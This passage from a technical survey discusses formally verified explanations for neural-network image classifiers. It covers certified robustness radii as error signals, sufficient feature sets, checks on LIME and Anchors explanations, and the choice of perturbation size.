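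Even with rates this good, most alarms are false because the network classifies 98.62% of images correctly. Out of 10,000 ordinary images, a threshold of 0.010 would reject about 104 of the 138 misclassified ones and about 296 correctly classified ones. Accuracy on the accepted images would rise to 99.6%, but the threshold would reject 4% of all images, three quarters of them unnecessarily. This may be worthwhile if a person can look at the rejected images.

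On CIFAR-10, the method failed against the fast gradient attack. The average radius of the adversarial inputs was about as large as that of correctly classified inputs, or larger. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the networks' low accuracy, which ranged from 65% to 74%.

The attacks in the experiment were not designed to avoid detection. Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump search for the closest counterexample, so their outputs lie just beyond the decision boundary and have tiny radii. In the running example, the counterexample (0.32, 0.42, 0.1) is 0.48 from the original input and has a radius of only 0.005. An attacker who moves farther, to (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) at distance 0.6, gets a radius of 0.125.

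Screening still increases the minimum change that an attacker provably has to make. Suppose the original input has radius r, and the program accepts only inputs with a certified radius of at least t. Any accepted adversarial input must be at least r + t from the original. If it were closer, some point on the straight line between them would lie inside both safe regions and would need two different predictions. With t = 0.01 and an original that passes the test, the attacker has to change some pixel by at least 0.02 (about five brightness steps), compared with a guarantee of 0.01 without screening.

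Liu and colleagues recognised that an attacker might aim for large radii, and proposed a second test that checks whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution. The test accepted some inputs with small radii as long as they did not disturb the distribution much. It worked when inputs of each kind arrived together, but made more mistakes when they were shuffled. It also assumes that the radii are normally distributed, which was not the case for nine of their 34 networks.

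In their later studies of radius distributions, Bosman and colleagues and Kielhöfer and colleagues computed radii only for correctly classified inputs, so these studies don't show whether radii separate correct from incorrect predictions. The weak correlation between different networks' radii does suggest that each network needs its own threshold.

### Explanation size as a warning

In the VeriX+ paper, Wu and colleagues propose using the size of the sufficient set as a similar signal. They report that it helps to detect incorrect predictions and out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. The idea is that a prediction that depends on many features is easier to change.

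Set size can reveal something that the margin and the radius do not. Two inputs of the running example, with freed features ranging over [0, 1], show this:

| Input | Margin | Radius | Minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.15 | {x2} |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.125 | {x1, x2, x3} |

The margins are equal and the radii are close, but the first prediction needs one fixed feature and the second needs all three.

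Computing a feature set can take hundreds of verifier queries, while the margin takes one run of the network and a radius threshold takes one query. Set size is therefore worth computing only if it catches errors that the margin and the radius threshold miss. Set size also depends on ε, the traversal order and the time limit. An input with many undecided features gets a large set even if the prediction is stable, so a threshold on set size is valid only for the exact procedure that produced it.

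Neither signal proves that a prediction is right, because a network that learned a misleading pattern from its training data can be stable and wrong.

### Checking heuristic explanations

Researchers can also use sufficient sets to test explanations that take less computation, such as those from LIME and Anchors. LIME runs the network on many random variations of an input, fits a simple linear model to the results and ranks the features by their weights. Anchors searches for a small set of features that keeps the prediction the same in most random samples.

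Few explanations from heuristic methods such as LIME and Anchors pass a formal check. As described earlier, Bassan and colleagues found that at most a quarter of the feature sets from Anchors were sufficient on each of three image datasets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had already tested heuristic explanations for boosted decision trees in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). On most of their datasets, the explanations were inadequate for the vast majority of inputs when the other features could take any value.

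People often assume that the highlighted features guarantee the prediction, and this check shows that they usually don't. LIME and Anchors weren't designed to provide that guarantee. LIME only ranks features, and Anchors looks for features that preserve the prediction with high probability under its sampling method. One counterexample is enough to fail the check, so these rates don't show how often the prediction would change in practice.

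A local ranking can be misleading, as in the running example. Close to (0.8, 0.9, 0.1), the margin changes equally with x1 and x2 and not at all with x3, so LIME with small variations would give weights of 1, 1 and 0. Keeping only x1 is insufficient when the other features vary over [0, 1]. Keeping x1 and x2 is sufficient, but so is keeping x2 alone. x3 has a weight of zero but belongs to the minimal sufficient set {x1, x3}, because it can change the prediction if it moves far enough.

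A heuristic explanation can still speed up the search for a verified one. If the deletion algorithm tries the explanation's features last, it tends to keep them and free the others. It also keeps any necessary features that the explanation left out. In the example, trying x3 first and then x1 and x2 in either order gives {x2}.

### Many sets for one prediction

A verified set can also mislead, because one prediction may have a very large number of minimal sets and the algorithm returns only one. For example, suppose a linear classifier predicts class A when the sum of its ten features exceeds 4.5, and all ten equal 1. If freed features range over [0, 1], fixing any five features guarantees the prediction but fixing only four does not, so there are 252 minimal sets. Showing one of them suggests that five features matter and five don't, although all ten play the same role.

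A program can list all the minimal sufficient sets by continuing the hitting-set search described earlier after it finds its first sufficient set. It shrinks each sufficient set it finds to a minimal one, saves that minimal set, and requires every later candidate set to leave out at least one of the saved set's features. The search ends when no candidate can both meet these requirements and contain at least one feature from every contrastive set found so far.

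In the running example, the search confirmed {x2} with its third query. Later choices must leave out x2, so only {x1, x3} remains, and the verifier confirms it. The search takes four queries to find both minimal sets and show there are no others. For an image, there are usually far too many minimal sets to list.

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, condense the list into a score for each feature, the share of minimal sets that contain it. For the linear classifier, every feature scores one half, which correctly shows that they are interchangeable. In the running example, each feature also scores one half, since each is in one of the two sets. But x2 is sufficient by itself, while x1 and x3 are sufficient only together. A score that divides each set's credit among its members would give x2 twice as much as x1 or x3. Any such score depends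 on a choice about how to assign credit, and unlike the minimal sets, it doesn't guarantee anything about the prediction.

An option that takes less computation is to find the features that belong to every minimal set. Changing any one of these features alone can change the prediction, so one query per feature identifies them all. At a small ε, there may be no such features.

### Making the sets readable

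For images, even a single feature set can be hard to read. De Palma and colleagues call one of their standard sets for a handwritten digit too large to be meaningful. FaVeX separately lists the pixels with counterexamples, which are fewer and easier to read, but the guarantee covers only the full set.

A reader can also misinterpret a pixel's absence from the set, which means only that the pixel is unnecessary while the pixels in the set stay fixed. In the running example, {x1, x3} leaves out x2, although x2 determines the prediction by itself.

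In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023) select neurons instead of pixels, which leaves less to inspect. Starting from a finished robustness proof, they search the last layer before the scores for a few neurons that are enough for the proof to succeed, then visualise the input patterns to which those neurons respond. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, proofs for ordinary networks relied on patterns that looked irrelevant to the class. Proofs for networks with certified training avoided these patterns but also lost some meaningful ones. Combining adversarial and certified training gave the most sensible results.

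A sufficient set of neurons gives a weaker guarantee than a sufficient set of features. Banerjee and colleagues remove the other neurons by setting their outgoing weights to zero, whereas a freed feature can take any value in its range. In the running example, removing the second ReLU leaves score B at zero, which makes class A look safer than it is. The selected neurons can show what a proof relied on, but they don't by themselves prove that the original network keeps its prediction. A person also has to judge whether a pattern looks meaningful.

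### Explanations against one dangerous class

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) narrows the explanation to one rival class that the user chooses. In the paper's example, the class closest to a stop sign is "no passing", so an explanation that covers every rival class may mostly reflect this fairly harmless confusion rather than the dangerous one with a 60 km/h limit.

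ViTaX ranks the features by how strongly they affect a switch to a chosen target class. Starting from the most sensitive feature, it uses binary search to find the longest run of features that can all vary by up to ε without the target's score reaching that of the predicted class. This takes about log₂ n queries. In the running example, with ε = 0.5, target class B and the order x1, x2, x3, the search returns {x1}. The network keeps predicting class A if x1 changes by up to 0.5, but not if x2 changes too.

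This result lists the features that may change, whereas a sufficient set lists the features held fixed. The corresponding sufficient set is {x2, x3}, which is larger than necessary because {x2} is enough. ViTaX tries the most sensitive features first, while the deletion algorithm works best when it tries them last. ViTaX therefore finds how much of the most sensitive part of the input can vary, and the deletion algorithm finds how little of the input has to stay fixed.

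The guarantee is also narrower than the phrase "the classification persists" suggests. Wang and colleagues verify only that the predicted class stays ahead of a chosen class, so with three or more classes, a third could still score highest.

Considering only one rival class can also shorten ordinary sufficient sets. A set that is sufficient against every rival is also sufficient against any one of them, so the smallest set for one rival is never larger than the smallest set for all. A user who only wants to know why the network didn't choose a particular class can therefore get a shorter explanation, but its guarantee covers only that class.

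### Changes larger than ε

A set computed at a small ε gives no guarantee for larger changes. At ε = 8/255, it covers changes of up to eight brightness steps per pixel, while a shadow or a sticker can change a pixel by a hundred.

Raising ε brings in unrealistic images, as described earlier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem when verifying circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, and adds that a small ε makes the circuits trivial. It takes its ε values from earlier work or from trials that balance size against robustness. Neither method shows that a chosen ε matches the changes that occur in use.

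Users can compute sets for several values of ε instead of relying on one. A set that is sufficient at a large ε is also sufficient at every smaller one, so the deletion algorithm can start from it and free more features as ε shrinks. In the running example, this gives {x1, x3} at ε = 0.6, {x1} at 0.5 and the empty set at 0.4. The sets are nested, so one picture can show them all, with each pixel coloured by the smallest ε at which it is fixed. For changes in shadow or brightness, a query about the specific change, as in the runway study, is more informative than a larger ball.

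### Do the explanations help people?

Smaller sets are easier to display, but people may not understand them better. The experiments with VeriX, VeriX+, FaVeX and FAME described earlier measured set sizes and running times. Wang and colleagues list fidelity, number of features and robustness among their measures. None of these quantities measures what a person learns from an explanation.

A direct test would show people an image, the network's prediction and an explanation, and ask them to predict what the network does when certain pixels change. A second group would do the same without the explanation, and a third with an explanation from LIME or Anchors. The test should include changes larger than ε, because people may wrongly assume the guarantee covers them. It should also include images that the network misclassifies, since a proof that a set is sufficient could make people trust a wrong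 answer more.
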